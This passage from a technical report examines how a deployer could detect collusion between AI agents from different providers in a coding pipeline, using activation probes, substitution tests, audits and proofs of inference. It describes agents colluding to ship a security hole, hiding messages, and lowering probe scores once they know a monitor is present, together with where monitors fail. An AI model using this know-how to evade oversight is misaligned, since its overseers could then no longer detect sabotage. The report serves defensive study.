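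Even a group of different open-weight models would cause difficulties. AcMAS's solution, which is simple in theory, is to give each type of model its own centroid and threshold. The firm could build one centroid for its orchestrator and another for its tester, and never compare the two models' activations directly. In HELIOS, Peak Suspicion, Deception Split and Asymmetry Probe need only one score per agent, so they could work on a mixed group if the firm first put each model's scores on a common scale.

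Activation Alignment and Sorted Concatenation use the activations themselves, so they would not work directly on agents built from different models. These two were the only statistics that did better than chance on the agents that approved each other's work. Bakker and Louizos's anchor texts might make the activations comparable, but only for models whose activations the monitor can obtain.

Missing activations are the more serious problem. Suppose the coder and the reviewer are colluding, and each one's probe score rises by 2 standard deviations. As in the earlier illustration, the scores are independent and normally distributed, and the monitor raises an alarm when their sum is higher than it would be in 99% of honest jobs. If the monitor observes m models and c of them are colluding, the chance of detection is

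P(Z > 2.33 − 2c/√m),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The sum of the colluders' rises is 2c, and the sum of m independent scores has a standard deviation of √m. This calculation is also the report's own illustration, not a result from either paper. The last column shows what happens if the monitor uses the highest score instead, again with 1% false alarms.

| Models the monitor can observe | Caught by the sum of the scores | Caught by the highest score |
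|---|---|---|
| All four | 37% | 38% |
| All but the reviewer | 12% | 24% |
| Only the orchestrator and the tester | 1% | 1% |

Losing the reviewer's score cuts detection by about two thirds if the monitor adds up the scores, and by about a third if it uses the highest one. Detection falls more with the sum because the sum still includes the noise from two honest models but now has the signal from only one colluder. A monitor with a missing score also can no longer dismiss a single suspicious model on the grounds that collusion takes two, because the partner may be one that it can't observe.

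The last row shows the firm's actual situation. The detection rate equals the false alarm rate, so the firm could not use an alarm to judge whether the coder and the reviewer were colluding. Better probes on the two open models would not help if those models' activations were the same whether or not the other two colluded.

Collecting more jobs would help only if the remaining activations carried some signal. Adding up the scores from ten independent jobs would raise detection from 12% to 91% if only the reviewer's activations were missing. If both colluders' activations were missing, detection would stay at 1% however many jobs the firm collected.

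The open models may still react to the colluders' messages. The orchestrator reads the patch and the review, and its activations might reflect an oddly brief review or an explanation that doesn't fit the code. If this raised both open models' scores by half a standard deviation, the sum of the two scores would catch 5% of collusion in a single job and 46% over ten jobs. The data-processing inequality still limits what such a reaction can reveal, and perfectly disguised messages would produce no reaction.

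The existing HELIOS probe is also poorly suited to detecting such a reaction. Its training examples of honest behaviour come from agents that sat on the same committees as the colluders and read the same public messages, so the probe learns to treat any reaction those messages caused in the honest agents as normal. The firm would need a probe trained to distinguish honest agents whose colleagues were colluding from honest agents whose colleagues were not. NARCBench contains runs of both kinds, but Rose and colleagues do not report training such a probe.

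## Whether collusion probes read an instruction or a decision

In NARCBench, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had a secret instruction to collude. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by detecting the instruction, whatever the agents decided. If the firm's reviewer read an attacker's note asking it to ignore the hole and refused, a probe that detects instructions would raise the same alarm as if the reviewer had agreed.

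Rose and colleagues took some precautions against this. They put the instruction only in the colluders' system prompts, gave all four agents identical prompts for the final vote, and varied the wording so that no single phrase marked a colluder. But an agent's activations at the end of a message depend on everything in its context, including the system prompt. They also trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as expected. Neither half had been instructed to collude, though, so this control can't show whether the main probe was detecting the instruction.

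### Agents that refuse

Mohsin and Rahman published a more direct test in November 2026. They reused NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios and wrote 36 more about code review, in which a board decides whether to merge a change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check. Three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discuss the case in public for four rounds and then vote. During the first three rounds, one or more agents receive a private brief to steer the group toward the wrong option, called the target, without anyone noticing. If several agents have the brief, they can also message one another privately. Mohsin and Rahman report 2,500 committee and 1,476 code-review episodes, although their table of committee episodes adds up to 4,300.

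The important addition is a group of refusers, which receive the same brief and the same invitation to the private channel, plus a note saying that they have decided not to go along with it. They refuse in 681 of 706 private replies. Other agents coordinate privately for an honest purpose, or openly admit that they prefer the target. In separate episodes, the brief ends by leaving the choice to the agents.

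Mohsin and Rahman added these groups because an earlier version of the benchmark was too easy. A probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on it, but gave failed attempts the same scores as successful ones and flagged every agent that was told to collude but had no partners.

### Scoring after the vote

A collusion attempt succeeds only if every colluder votes for the target, so a monitor that sees the votes needs little else to detect a successful attempt. Mohsin and Rahman tested a rule that flags an episode if anyone voted for the target. It reached an AUROC of 0.990 on successful attempts without examining the model, but it detected nothing before the vote. When two language models judged the public discussion, their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.67 if they had to judge before the vote.

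It is less clear how much this inflated NARCBench's own scores. Mohsin and Rahman write that its Core part has the same problem. But Rose and colleagues say in one appendix that the Core activations come from the three discussion rounds, before the vote, and in another that they come from the final recommendation. On Transfer they did use the final round, which in the code review family includes each agent's vote to approve or reject the change.

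Only 412 of Mohsin and Rahman's 1,000 committee attempts succeeded. Their main results count all 1,000 and score them before the vote.

### Colluders against refusers

Scored this way, a probe trained by NARCBench's published method caught 6% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The training data included no agent that received the brief and refused.

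AcMAS did little better. Its code is not public, so Mohsin and Rahman reimplemented its detection step, which flags agents whose activations are far from the normal average. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of the agents that coordinated honestly and 19% of ordinary agents. If the firm already knew that an agent had received the brief, a flag would multiply the odds that the agent was colluding by only 88/85, or about 1.04.

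This is only partly a failure, since AcMAS is supposed to find agents that an attacker has reached, and the attacker did reach the refusers. But Xu and colleagues' repair would then alter the activations of an agent that was already behaving well. The reimplementation also may not match the original closely, because Xu and colleagues reported false alarms on only 4–7% of honest agents.

One remedy is to include refusers among the honest training examples. Mohsin and Rahman did this in their hard-negative probe, along with the other groups that resemble colluders. The probe caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. However, only the refusers' prompts contained the note about refusing, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting a brief without the note.

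To find out, Mohsin and Rahman ran the same public messages through the model again, with the brief, the note and all private messages removed from the context. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in three other settings, to 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. So most of the near-perfect score depended on the removed text.

The original activations could still have contained a decision, despite the fall. If an agent decided to collude because of the brief, removing the brief also removes its reason to collude. The second run is then closer to an honest agent rereading a colluder's message, and the probe no longer has access to the computation that produced that message. The two groups now differ only in their public messages, so 0.61 measures how much the probe can recover from those messages. The probe's training data also included no colluders'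 messages with the brief removed, which could have lowered the score further.

Comparing agents that had the same brief but behaved differently gives better evidence. In some runs the colluders made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The hard-negative probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted on the brief. Among runs with a brief and no refusal note, an alarm therefore multiplies the odds that the agents acted on the brief by about 1.5. This is much weaker evidence about their behaviour than an AUROC of 1.00 suggests.

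Even the position and length of messages can produce high scores. A classifier using only four surface features, such as message length and speaking order, separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC against refusers was only 0.54. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found the same weakness in probes that look for instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output. Position and length alone scored 0.91–0.98 on the standard test. In applications they had been trained on, the probes typically flagged 80% of conversations that matched the attacked ones but lacked the planted instruction. Adding such conversations to the training data cut this to 17%.

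Many deception probes similarly confuse an instruction to lie with a decision to lie. Natarajan and colleagues describe a common method in which researchers give a model the same factual statements after either an honest or a dishonest system prompt, then train the probe to predict which prompt the model had. The model never chooses whether to lie. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (Boxo, Neelappa and Raval, 2025) reports that removing text that reveals a behaviour, such as the system prompt, lowered probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

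### Collusion that nobody argues for

Mohsin and Rahman also question the comparison between probes and text monitors. They had a language model label which option each message argued for, and its labels matched the majority view of three people on 97% of a sample of 60. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. A classifier that received every agent's public position in every round caught none of these silent attempts and only 5% of all attempts. The hard-negative probe caught 77% of the silent ones.

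This gap doesn't show that the text monitors read badly, because a text monitor can't find evidence that isn't in the text. But Mohsin and Rahman go too far when they treat 5% as the most that any reader of the public record could catch. Among their own text monitors, Mistral-Small-24B caught 25% of attempts and a simple classifier based on word counts caught 20%. These monitors may have picked up on tone or hedging. The 5% is at best a limit for monitors that consider only which option each agent supports.

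Mohsin and Rahman count a run as an attempt whenever an agent received the brief without the refusal note, so some of the silent attempts may not have involved any attempt to collude. If a probe flags an agent that received the brief but did nothing with it, the probe has detected the brief but is scored as having detected collusion. Silent attempts also mattered less to the outcome, making up only 19% of successful attempts.

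### Free choices

Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe on the episodes in which agents chose for themselves whether to join the scheme. 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. All of them had the same brief, so the probe could not separate the two groups by detecting the brief. This decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios.

The table compares it with the hard-negative probe. The last column gives something other than the agent's decision that could explain a high score.

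| Groups compared | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 | Only the refusers have a note about refusing |
| Colluders and refusers, brief and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 | The groups wrote different public messages |
| Free choice, joined or refused | 0.86 | 0.98 | Earlier private messages state the choice |
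| Trained-in goal and honest training | 0.995 | 0.928 | Training left some other trace in the weights |

The free-choice comparison comes closest to isolating a decision but doesn't fully succeed. Agents with partners tell those partners in private whether they will take part, and that message is still in their context when they speak in public, so the probe may be detecting the earlier "yes" rather than an intention. Its worst false alarms fit this explanation, since they come from agents that agreed in private to coordinate honestly.

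The 0.73 shows that the decision probe can recover more than the hard-negative probe from the public messages alone. The decision probe is still a weak monitor. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 19% of attempts, and 45% after Mohsin and Rahman added more kinds of honest agents to its training data. Training on more agents that joined made almost no difference.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) offers some support for training probes on free choices. Probes trained on lies that Llama-3.1-70B told without instructions reached 0.999 on instructed lies, while probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on uninstructed ones. The experiment covers one model, and the labels for uninstructed lies came from another language model.

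A probe can also detect an approaching act without detecting that the act is wrong. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent presses another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a password-like token, that its operator has told it to protect. Nobody instructs the agent to leak it. A probe read Qwen3-32B's activations just before each reply and ranked replies that would leak the secret above others from the same scenario and round, with an AUROC of 0.98. A word-count classifier trained on the same cases reached 0.96, so the activations added little. The probe also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed. A similar probe on the firm's coder might show that it was about to add a cancellation function, but not whether it represented the function as unsafe.

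### A goal in the weights

In their last test, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-14B on replies from colluders, without the brief that had prompted those replies, and another on replies from agents that had coordinated honestly. Both copies then received the same honest prompts in ten new scenarios. The copy trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96% of the time, and the other never did.

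The hard-negative probe separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, although neither had a brief for it to detect. The AUROC was still 0.991 on public messages sent before any colluder had publicly argued for the target. So this probe can't be detecting only instructions. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it mainly detects an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, whether the goal comes from the prompt or from training.

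Another experiment supports this interpretation. Erasing the probe's direction from colluders' activations reduced successful collusion from 41% of attempts to 26%, while erasing a random direction made no such difference. Adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude. The direction seems to contribute to collusion, but it isn't enough to cause it on its own.

Still, the two copies differ in everything they learned from their training replies, including style. The test used only ten scenarios, and the trained-in goal was only to push, with partners, for the option that the evidence did not support. The high AUROC also would not have given the firm a usable alarm. At the threshold set on the original benchmark, the hard-negative probe flagged every run with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of runs with honest training and 28% of runs with the unmodified model. The decision probe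 raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with the goal.

### Colluders that know about the probe

Agents may behave differently if they know someone is monitoring their activations. *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations* (Das, Ponde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes from NARCBench Core. According to summaries by Rose and colleagues and by Mohsin and Rahman, the probes still ranked colluders above honest agents about as well as before, but detected fewer colluders at a fixed threshold.

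These two findings are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every agent's score falls by the same amount δ, then

P(s₁ − δ > s₀ − δ) = P(s₁ > s₀),

where s₁ is a colluder's score and s₀ an honest agent's. But the chance that a colluder's score exceeds a fixed threshold t falls from P(s₁ > t) to P(s₁ > t + δ).

Mohsin and Rahman ran a similar test. Their monitor caught 87% of attempts at first, 71% when the agents knew about it, and 55% when the colluders also had instructions to evade it. If the scores were normally distributed, uniform drops of about 0.6 and 1.0 standard deviations from the first condition would be enough to produce these declines. False alarms fell almost to zero, which also fits a general drop in scores. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost detections.

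A deployer could prepare for this by telling all its agents about the monitor from the start and setting the threshold under those conditions. That would not help much against an agent that had learned in training to evade the probe, a case Mohsin and Rahman did not test. In their own, milder check, Rose and colleagues told Qwen3-32B only that it was in an evaluation. Averaged over Transfer and Stego, Deception Split's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.82, while Activation Alignment's rose from 0.55 to 0.66.

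### Running the checks on a closed coder

The firm could repeat nearly all of these tests on its orchestrator and its tester. It could give each a brief, create refusers, replay the messages without the brief, and fine-tune one copy to have a hidden goal. With company A's coder, it could do only the parts that need nothing more than text. For example, it could offer the coder a chance to collude and count how often it accepts, but it could not check whether a probe separates the acceptances from the refusals.

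If company A adds its own instructions before the firm's, the firm can't run the coder without company A's instructions, so it can't make a proper comparison. A goal in the coder's weights is even harder to isolate, because the test requires a second version of the model without that goal.

Suppose company A ran a collusion probe and told the firm that the probe had fired during the billing job. The coder might have obeyed a planted note, or read one and refused. It might have been following company A's own instructions or a goal from its training, or the probe's threshold might have been wrong for this kind of work. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee decisions and code review without adjusting the threshold, a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other.

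Such an alarm could still help, because a probe that detects instructions is most useful to someone who can't see them. Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic already runs probes for planted instructions on tool outputs in many of its products. If an alarm led the firm to a note it had missed in its files, the firm could remove the note, run the job again and see whether the hole disappeared. If there was no note, only company A could check its hidden instructions and replay the coder without them.

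## Ways to inspect a system whose models belong to different companies

Without help from company A or company B, the firm can try using open-weight models where inspection matters most, or changing one model at a time and comparing the results. It needs the providers' help to learn anything from the closed models' activations.

### Open-weight models for the decisive steps

The most direct way to inspect the coder is to use one that the firm runs itself. The firm mainly wants to understand why one model wrote the hole and why another approved it, so a closed model could still search the documentation. The firm could also keep company B's reviewer and run an open-weight one beside it, which would add one call per patch.

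The best open-weight models generally lag behind the best closed ones, and some of their progress may depend on closed models. The Decoder mentions a suspicion that Zhipu AI's open model GLM-5.2 learned from the output of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If so, the gap could widen as providers hide more of that output.

Combining several open models recovers some of the lost capability. Ghosh and colleagues trained their orchestrator on three open-weight models with 8 billion weights each. The best of the three scored 72.4% alone on HumanEval's short Python programs, and the combination scored 88.4%. The gains on MMLU and GSM8K were about four points. The models are small, the tests are fairly easy, and the training also rewarded agreement with a much larger model, so the figures don't show how much capability a firm would lose on a hard billing bug.

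The firm can use its own old bugs to measure how much performance it would lose by switching to an open-weight coder. Suppose company A's coder fixes 80 out of 100 and an open-weight coder fixes 70. The firm could try the open-weight coder first and send company A only the bugs that still fail their tests, so that 70 of the 100 patches come from a model the firm can inspect. It would have to pay for the hardware, and it would still face all the problems that probes have even when every activation is available.

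### Replacing one subagent

A substitution test measures how much a subagent changes the outcome. Let Y be 1 if a job succeeds and 0 if it fails. The effect of a subagent is

effect = mean of Y with the subagent − mean of Y with a substitute,

where the jobs and all the other models stay the same. The substitute can be another model, or nothing at all if the system can run without that step. The choice matters, because a coder may look indispensable beside no coder and quite ordinary beside its closest competitor.

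Suppose the firm runs 200 old bugs through its system. With company A's coder, 150 jobs succeed, and with the substitute, 138 do. The effect is 0.75 − 0.69 = 0.06, or six percentage points. If the two coders had worked on separate random samples of bugs, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But the firm can compare them bug by bug. If company A's coder alone succeeded on 20 bugs and the substitute alone on 8, the standard error falls to about 2.6 points, so the difference is more likely to be real.

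Redundancy can make an important model look useless. If two reviewer models catch exactly the same flaws, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a measured effect of zero, even though removing both would let all of those flaws through.

Interaction causes the opposite error. In the earlier audit example, the coder left a hole in 10% of its patches, and the reviewer missed 80% of those holes but only 20% of the holes in a general test set. Suppose a substitute coder leaves holes just as often, but the reviewer misses only 20% of them. Suppose also that a substitute reviewer misses 20% of holes no matter who wrote the patch.

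| Coder | Reviewer | Patches shipped with a hole |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's | Company B's | 8% |
| Substitute | Company B's | 2% |
| Company A's | Substitute | 2% |
| Substitute | Substitute | 2% |

Replacing either model reduces bad patches by six points, from eight to two, and replacing both also leaves two. The two effects can't be added, because they would total twelve points, more than the original eight. The interaction is 8 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 6 points, so three quarters of the harm comes from this particular pairing.

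A large interaction is a good reason to investigate the pair, but it doesn't prove collusion, because a blind spot shared by the two models would produce the same table. Even honest models with unrelated mistakes show a small interaction, because a hole ships only if one model writes it and the other misses it. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. Four models with one substitute each make 16 versions of the system.

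Success rates can also miss damage. When Ghosh and colleagues removed the most important expert from their system, accuracy fell only a little, but they warn that redundancy may explain some of this apparent robustness. In their example, a weaker expert takes over a mathematics problem and reaches the right number through muddled steps. The firm should therefore have someone read a sample of the patches from each version, in addition to counting the tests they pass.

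The substitution test requires control over which models run, but not access to any model's internals. A deployer that also rents the orchestrator can't make INFORM's gradient measurements, but Ghosh and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the deployer can still alter the prompts and count how often each expert receives work. Counting requires a log of calls, which Sakana AI doesn't give to Fugu's customers.

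Ghosh and colleagues also studied a system that tries three models in turn and stops when one is confident enough. Most runs stopped at the first model, but the decision to stop was more sensitive to a later model's uncertainty. They calculated uncertainty from token probabilities, so a deployer could not repeat the analysis with a provider that withholds those probabilities.

Rare sabotage is the hardest kind for tests like this to detect. If the coder leaves no deliberate hole in n test jobs, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. The firm would need about 3,000 clean jobs to rule out a rate of one in a thousand, and the coder might still behave differently if it recognised the tests.

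### Rebuilding the workflow from the outside

A deployer that can't change a system's components can try to build an imitation of the system. *AgentXRay* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this using only the system's inputs and outputs. It starts with building blocks that each combine a role (such as analyst or coder), a language model, a style of reasoning and some tools. It joins blocks into a chain, runs the chain on a task and compares the result with the hidden system's output. A tree search then tries more chains that start like the ones that scored well, along with some that start differently. The result is a chain of steps that a person can read and edit.

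AgentXRay imitated five systems, including ChatGPT on 3D modelling and Gemini on scientific problems. The comparison score runs from 0 to 1, and half of it depends on the algorithms and control flow in the code each system produced. AgentXRay averaged 0.426, compared with 0.339 for an earlier search method and 0.299 for Claude Opus 4.5 with tools. Three people judged 30 pairs of outputs, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the score, so the score is a reasonable but rough guide.

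A good imitation need not have the same structure as the original. AgentXRay's highest score, 0.557, was for a two-step chain imitating MetaGPT, a system that assigns the roles of a software company to different agents. MetaGPT called five roles every time Ghosh and colleagues ran it on programming problems. It may have used fewer for the plotting tasks in AgentXRay's test, but quite different workflows can clearly produce similar code.

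Shi, Zhang and colleagues aim to match a system's outputs and don't claim to recover its hidden internals. Their chains also cannot represent agents that work in parallel. An imitation of company A's coder would give the firm guesses about how the coder works, for example that it plans first and tests last. It wouldn't help explain the hole, because a different model would have written the imitation's patch. The search also took about 13 million tokens to imitate ChatDev, which writes programs with several files.

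### Readable copies of the agents' messages

If company A's coder uses subagents of its own, the firm may want to know what they told one another. After OpenAI encrypted these messages in Codex, Remizov proposed keeping the encryption and adding a readable copy for the developer. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026) describes a modified version of Codex he wrote to demonstrate this. It can send messages encrypted, encrypted with an audit copy, or in plain text. The copy is saved in the local history, limited to 8 KiB per message, and the task also appears on the developer's screen. An OpenAI contributor declined the changes.

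A readable copy takes almost no storage. It is harder to ensure that the copy matches the message, because Codex receives the instruction already encrypted. The readable text must therefore come either from OpenAI's server, which could copy the instruction before encrypting it, or from the main agent, which could write it out a second time. A deceptive agent could write two different instructions. The server's copy would be more trustworthy, though the developer would still be relying on OpenAI.

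OpenAI's willingness to allow a readable copy of the messages on the customer's machine probably depends on why it encrypts them, which it hasn't explained. The copy would do little harm if OpenAI only wants to avoid storing readable text on its own servers, but it would expose the instructions if OpenAI wants to stop competitors from training on them. A compromise would be to encrypt the copy with a key that an independent auditor holds and uses only after an incident.

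With such copies, the firm could check whether the coder's main agent had asked a subagent to leave out the identity check. It still couldn't see why the agent had asked, and a well-disguised message would look as innocent in the copy as in the original.

### Probe results from the providers

Company A could run a probe on the coder and return the score with the patch. This would take little compute, since a linear probe needs one multiplication per activation. No major provider appears to offer this. The interface in OpenAI's *Multi-agent* documentation would be a good place to start, because all the subagents in a request share one model, so OpenAI could use the same probe on every agent.

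For the bug-fixing job, the firm would need scores from both companies on a common scale. A raw score of 2.3 means nothing to someone who doesn't know how honest jobs usually score. A likelihood ratio for collusion would be more useful. Suppose company A reports a ratio of 3 and company B reports 4. If the scores are otherwise independent, the firm can multiply them to get 12. If one job in 1,000 involves collusion, the probability for this job is then about 1.2%, which might justify a closer look at the patch but not an accusation.

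Multiplying separate scores misses any evidence that lies only in the relationship between the two models. For example, each company might measure one feature of its model that is either 0 or 1. In honest jobs, the two values are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the models collude, each value is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two always match. Neither company could detect this alone. A firm that received both values could, because a match is twice as likely under collusion as in honest jobs, and ten matches in ten jobs are 1,024 times as likely.

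Someone would first have to find out which features to compare. That would take examples of the coder and the reviewer colluding, and activations recorded from both models during the same jobs. Company A can't collect this data without company B's help. The two companies compete, and neither has much reason to show the other how its model represents a security vulnerability.

Providers would also worry that the scores would help attackers. Anyone who can see a probe's score can keep rewriting a prompt until the score falls. A provider could reduce this risk by releasing scores late, rounding them, or giving them only to customers it has checked. But the firm would still have to trust company A to run the probe and report the result honestly.

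### An outside auditor with access to both models

An independent auditor could avoid some of these conflicts. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only query a model miss problems that white-box access would reveal. By 2026, works such as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* addressed how companies could grant that access safely. These proposals mostly concern one developer's model at a time, but auditing company A's coder alone would not reveal how company B's reviewer responds to it.

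Oldfield and colleagues' replays suggest how a joint audit might work after the models have finished a job. The auditor could replay the coder's side of the job on company A's servers, then the reviewer's side on company B's. With Bakker and Louizos's anchor texts, the auditor could take away and compare only each model's angles to the anchors, leaving the raw activations and weights with the companies.

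The auditor could also run the experiments that the firm can't. It could replay the coder without company A's instructions, or change the activations behind the cancellation function and send the resulting patch to the reviewer. Finding out whether the reviewer's behaviour depends on something hidden in the patch would probably take experiments like this that involve both companies at once.

This kind of audit requires everyone to agree in advance. Each company must keep the exact version of its model and every token from the job, including hidden reasoning, which it may have promised other customers it would delete. The firm must let the auditor read its billing program, and the auditor needs some assurance that the model it examines is the one that did the job. The audit would suit an investigation after a serious incident, or a random sample of jobs, much better than routine checks on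 every patch.

### Proving which model ran

A zero-knowledge proof can assure an auditor that a reply came from a particular model without revealing the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds it to one set of weights. With each reply, it sends a proof that the committed model produced that output from the given input. *NanoZK* (2026), one of several systems for doing this, has the auditor supply an input, receive the answer with its proof, and accept the answer only if the proof for every layer matches the published commitment.

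Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives four reasons. The prover must redo the model's arithmetic in a number system that AI chips handle badly. It must also account for every intermediate value, which takes far more data than the model contains, compute commitments to all of that data, and move the data in and out of the chip's memory when it doesn't fit. The table shows some of the overhead. Its rows are only roughly comparable because the hardware and security settings differ.

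| Proof system | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Up to 174 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second |

The Llama-2 figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the others from Xia and colleagues. Attestable's speed would be practical for many jobs, but at zkLLM's speed, a coding session that processes 200,000 tokens would need about 22 hours of proving, even if proving time rose only in proportion to length.

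Proving only a random sample of the computation reduces the work required. In the method from *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to the activations at every boundary between parts of the model before learning which parts it must prove. The researchers tested this on models up to Llama-2-70B, with a single run at that size. On TinyLlama, doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, because most of that time is spent on the weights. One proof can therefore cover many requests, with much less proving time for each.

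Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, applies sampling to the kind of service that company A runs. Older proof systems replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with an integer version, which may pick a different token when two are nearly tied. Song's system leaves the normal software running, records intermediate values and proves a sample of them afterwards, allowing for rounding errors. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad and the proof covers k random samples, the chance of catching it is

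1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

When σ is one half, each extra sample halves the chance of escaping detection. Song wants that chance to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰ even if a provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, which requires at least 104 samples. The system uses 105 for each of three kinds of check, or 315 in total. A lighter version with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

These thresholds suit a customer who suspects that the provider is saving money with a cheaper model, but they suit the firm's problem less well. At the default setting, a provider can replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering both thresholds to 10% raises the number of samples to 2,073 and the cost about 6.6 times, but a provider could still alter up to 49 tokens in a 500-token patch, which might be more than it needs to remove an identity check.

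A proof also doesn't show why the model wrote the patch. Zero-knowledge systems are designed to hide activations, and Song's also hides the system prompt and the private reasoning. The coder and the reviewer could have different commitments and still be the same model, because a commitment that hides its contents includes random data, so the same weights can have many commitments. If the coder were Fugu, Sakana AI would also have to pass on proofs from its own suppliers.

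Proofs would be most useful combined with the other remedies. An auditor could check that the model it replays matches the commitment from the original job. In principle, company A could also prove that it ran an agreed probe on the committed activations and reported the true score, since the probe adds very little computation. None of these papers reports doing so.

Trusted hardware is a faster alternative. The chip measures the software loaded on it and signs the measurement with a built-in key, and the customer checks the signature. Song points out that the customer must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the method works only on chips with the necessary features, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Company A might have to change its hardware to offer it.

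Lighter checks take milliseconds but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a method that commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a few chosen activations and the weights that connect them. The method relies on an assumption about how well different computations can be told apart, and a company with a closed model may not want to reveal even those activations and weights. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a check that takes about 99 milliseconds after a reply and detects 96% of the alterations in its tests, compared with 83% for an earlier fingerprinting method. The check does not prove that the whole computation was correct.

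### What EU law requires deployers to log

Providers have little commercial reason to offer most of this, so the law may matter. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems throughout their lifetime. The logs must be detailed enough, given the system's purpose, to help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

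These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, a political agreement on 7 May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The article puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

According to the article, it is also easy to argue that a coding tool is high-risk if a team uses it to build financial software. That seems too broad. Annex III lists uses of the AI system itself, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness or screening job applicants, and fixing bugs in a billing program isn't one of them. If a bank used the same four models to decide on mortgages, that would be much closer to the listed uses.

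Even for that bank, Article 12 doesn't mention activations, and it doesn't expressly require a readable copy of every message between agents. A log showing that one agent sent another an encrypted instruction records an event, but it probably wouldn't be enough to identify a risk, particularly if the instruction determined who got a loan.

Article 25 could be more useful to the bank. A company that assembles a high-risk system and puts it into service under its own name generally counts as the system's "provider" under the Act, even if other companies supply the models. The article requires the provider to have a written agreement with those suppliers that specifies the information and technical access it needs to comply. When negotiating this agreement, the bank could ask for readable messages, advance notice of model changes, or a right to an outside audit. The Act doesn't name any of these,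 so the bank would have to show that it can't meet its obligations without them.
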